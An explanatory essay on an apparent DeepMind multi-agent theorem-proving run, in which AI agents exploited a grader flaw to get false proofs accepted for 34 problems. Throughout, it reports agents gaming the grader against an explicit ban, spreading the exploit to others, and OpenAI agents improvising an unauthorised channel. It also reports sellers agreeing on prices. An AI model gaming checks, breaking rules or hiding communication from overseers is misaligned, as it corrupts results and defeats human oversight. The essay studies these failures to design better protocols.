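The run began at 11:18. By 12:15, the agents had solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta found a flaw in the grader and used it to get a false proof accepted. Within 27 minutes, agents had submitted false solutions to all 34 remaining problems, and the grader had accepted every one.

The change of pace would have been easy to notice. The first 37 solutions took 57 minutes, or about 92 seconds each. The next 34 took about 48 seconds each, even though they included the unsolved conjectures. A program tracking the solution rate could have alerted a person well before the last solution.

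DeepMind's researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | ignored the ban on cheating and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5 | refused or hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | refused to use it and warned others, complained or stopped working |
| Unaware | 62 | never noticed the flaw and kept looking for real proofs |

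The headline figure of 14 percent understates how willing the agents were to cheat, because most of them didn't know about the flaw. Of the 38 that did, 14 (37 percent) used it. The Next Web says the behaviour also appeared in other, independent runs.

Although 86 of the 100 agents didn't cheat, 48 percent of the accepted solutions were false. The unaware agents couldn't prevent this by working honestly, because it took only one agent to submit a false proof for each problem. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members.

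### Why some agents changed their minds

The instructions warned every agent that the organisers would detect any attempt to get around the grader and give it no credit. Agents then saw false proofs pass the grader and appear in the library, with no consequences for whoever submitted them. One agent concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff".

The rule for awarding credit added to the pressure, because each problem closed permanently once an agent had submitted an accepted solution. A rival's false proof could therefore make all of an honest agent's work on that problem worthless. If the last 34 problems closed at a steady rate, an agent starting one of them had about 14 minutes on average before it closed. A proof that needed more than 27 minutes could earn no credit. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 472* that one of the researchers' explanations for the conversions was that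 some agents gave up on honest proofs after repeatedly losing problems to cheats.

There are good reasons to stop agents from solving the same problem twice, but other rules could do that with less pressure to rush. In AutoScientists, an agent claims an experiment before starting it, so a faster agent can't take it away halfway through. Alternatively, DeepMind could have given credit for every valid proof of a problem, so that an honest agent lost nothing when another agent cheated. The case study doesn't test either rule, so we can't say how many of the five converts would have stayed honest, and the nine exploiters might have cheated anyway.

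### Imitation and collusion

The agents mostly imitated one another. They opened the library to learn from successful proofs, worked out how the false ones had passed, and saved the method in their own notes. This required no agreement among them. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, by contrast, sellers agreed on minimum prices, and each seller gained when the others kept to the agreement. DeepMind's cheating agents were competing for a shrinking set of problems, so every false proof left fewer problems for the others.

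Some agents later passed the method on in messages, which comes closer to collusion because it helped other agents break the rules. But neither Clark nor The Next Web describes agents dividing up the problems, agreeing to protect one another or trying to hide the false proofs together.

Keeping false proofs out of the library, or no longer rewarding agents for copying them, would have done more to prevent the spread than monitoring messages or breaking up alliances. A monitor that searched messages for secret agreements would have missed the first stage, in which agents only read files that were meant to be read, and there were no alliances to break up.

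### How the protocol spread the fault and exposed it

The automatic library made one agent's discovery available to the other 99. EinsteinArena's agents also learned from one another's published solutions. Publishing accepted solutions works well as long as they are correct. In DeepMind's run, a single decision by the grader awarded the credit, closed the problem and offered the proof to everyone as an example, so one wrong decision did all three.

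The library could have separated these steps by holding each new proof until a second, independently written program had checked it. Even a fixed delay of 30 minutes would have hidden the false proofs for longer than the exploit took to spread. But a delay would also have held up genuine proofs that others could learn from, and prover-theta could still have cheated alone.

Public files also let other agents discover the cheating. An agent called prover-beta examined the library, realised that the accepted files contained no real mathematics and wrote to three colleagues. It also filed reports demanding that the organisers disqualify the cheats and announced in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until they acted. Another agent, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw in a private test, chose not to use it, warned everyone on the message board and then left.

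These warnings had little effect. Messages reached only the agents they were sent to, and posts on the board reached only the agents that read them. The 62 unaware agents had access to the board and the library, but they were busy with their own proofs. The organisers did not read the feedback channel until after the run. Clark notes that agents also had no way to dispute a claim, remove a false proof from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it. The false proofs therefore remained in the library, presented as successes, after two dozen agents had recognised the problem.

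A small addition to the interface might have helped by letting any agent mark a library entry as disputed and attach its reasons. Every later reader would then have seen the warning next to the proof. Agent B needed the same feature in the first example, to attach "one seed only" to agent A's result.

DeepMind's researchers argue that removing communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. Prover-theta did find the flaw alone and could have used it without colleagues. Without the library, though, the other cheating agents would have had to find the flaw themselves, so there might have been far fewer false solutions. But the agents would have lost honest collaboration too, and had fewer chances to catch the fraud. Developers also can't assume that agents without an official forum won't communicate. In 2026, OpenAI agents improvised an unauthorised shared channel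 on a public website.

### Sanctions or a better grader

The researchers argue that repairing the grader is not enough, because agents can keep looking for new flaws faster than people can fix them. They draw on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. In their view, the library is such a resource, and every false proof makes it less useful to everyone. The agents therefore need ways to settle disputes, a part in making the rules, and graduated sanctions, which start mild and grow more severe with each repeat offense. An agent might first lose credit for a false proof, then have to wait before submitting another proof, and finally lose access to the library.

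For this task, repairing the grader still seems more valuable than any sanction. A sound grader would have rejected all 34 false solutions, whatever the agents intended and whether or not anyone noticed. Building one is also a realistic goal in formal mathematics, where fixed rules determine whether a proof is valid. EinsteinArena's developers repeatedly strengthened their verifiers to exclude invalid solutions and numerical errors, without having to decide which agents were honest.

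Sanctions, on the other hand, require somebody to determine who cheated. If a program can do this reliably, the same program could have graded the proofs. If the agents decide, they may use the power against one another. For example, if any three complaints were enough to remove a proof, the 14 cheats could have removed every honest proof in the library. In the simulated conference described earlier, allied reviewers similarly marked down outsiders' papers. The whistleblowers' behaviour shows that some agents will report fraud without being asked, but DeepMind gave them no power to punish it, so we don't know how well they would have used such power.

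The researchers' argument is stronger for flaws that nobody has found yet. Developers can't repair a flaw until somebody notices it, and in this run, agents noticed first. Several whistleblowers and two of the converts described how to fix the grader. If anyone had been reading the reports, the developers could have paused the run before all the problems were solved. Reports from agents would matter even more in fields such as biology, where no program can check a finding as completely as Lean can check a proof.

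A dispute procedure could let agents challenge solutions without letting them decide the outcome. When an agent challenged a solution, the program would mark the library entry as disputed, ask for a second check by different software or a person, and keep the problem open until then. If the solution failed the check, its author would lose the credit and other agents could try again. This would remove the reward for cheating and make the organisers' warning believable. The procedure would also need to limit unfounded challenges, since an agent could otherwise delay its rivals by challenging everything they submitted.
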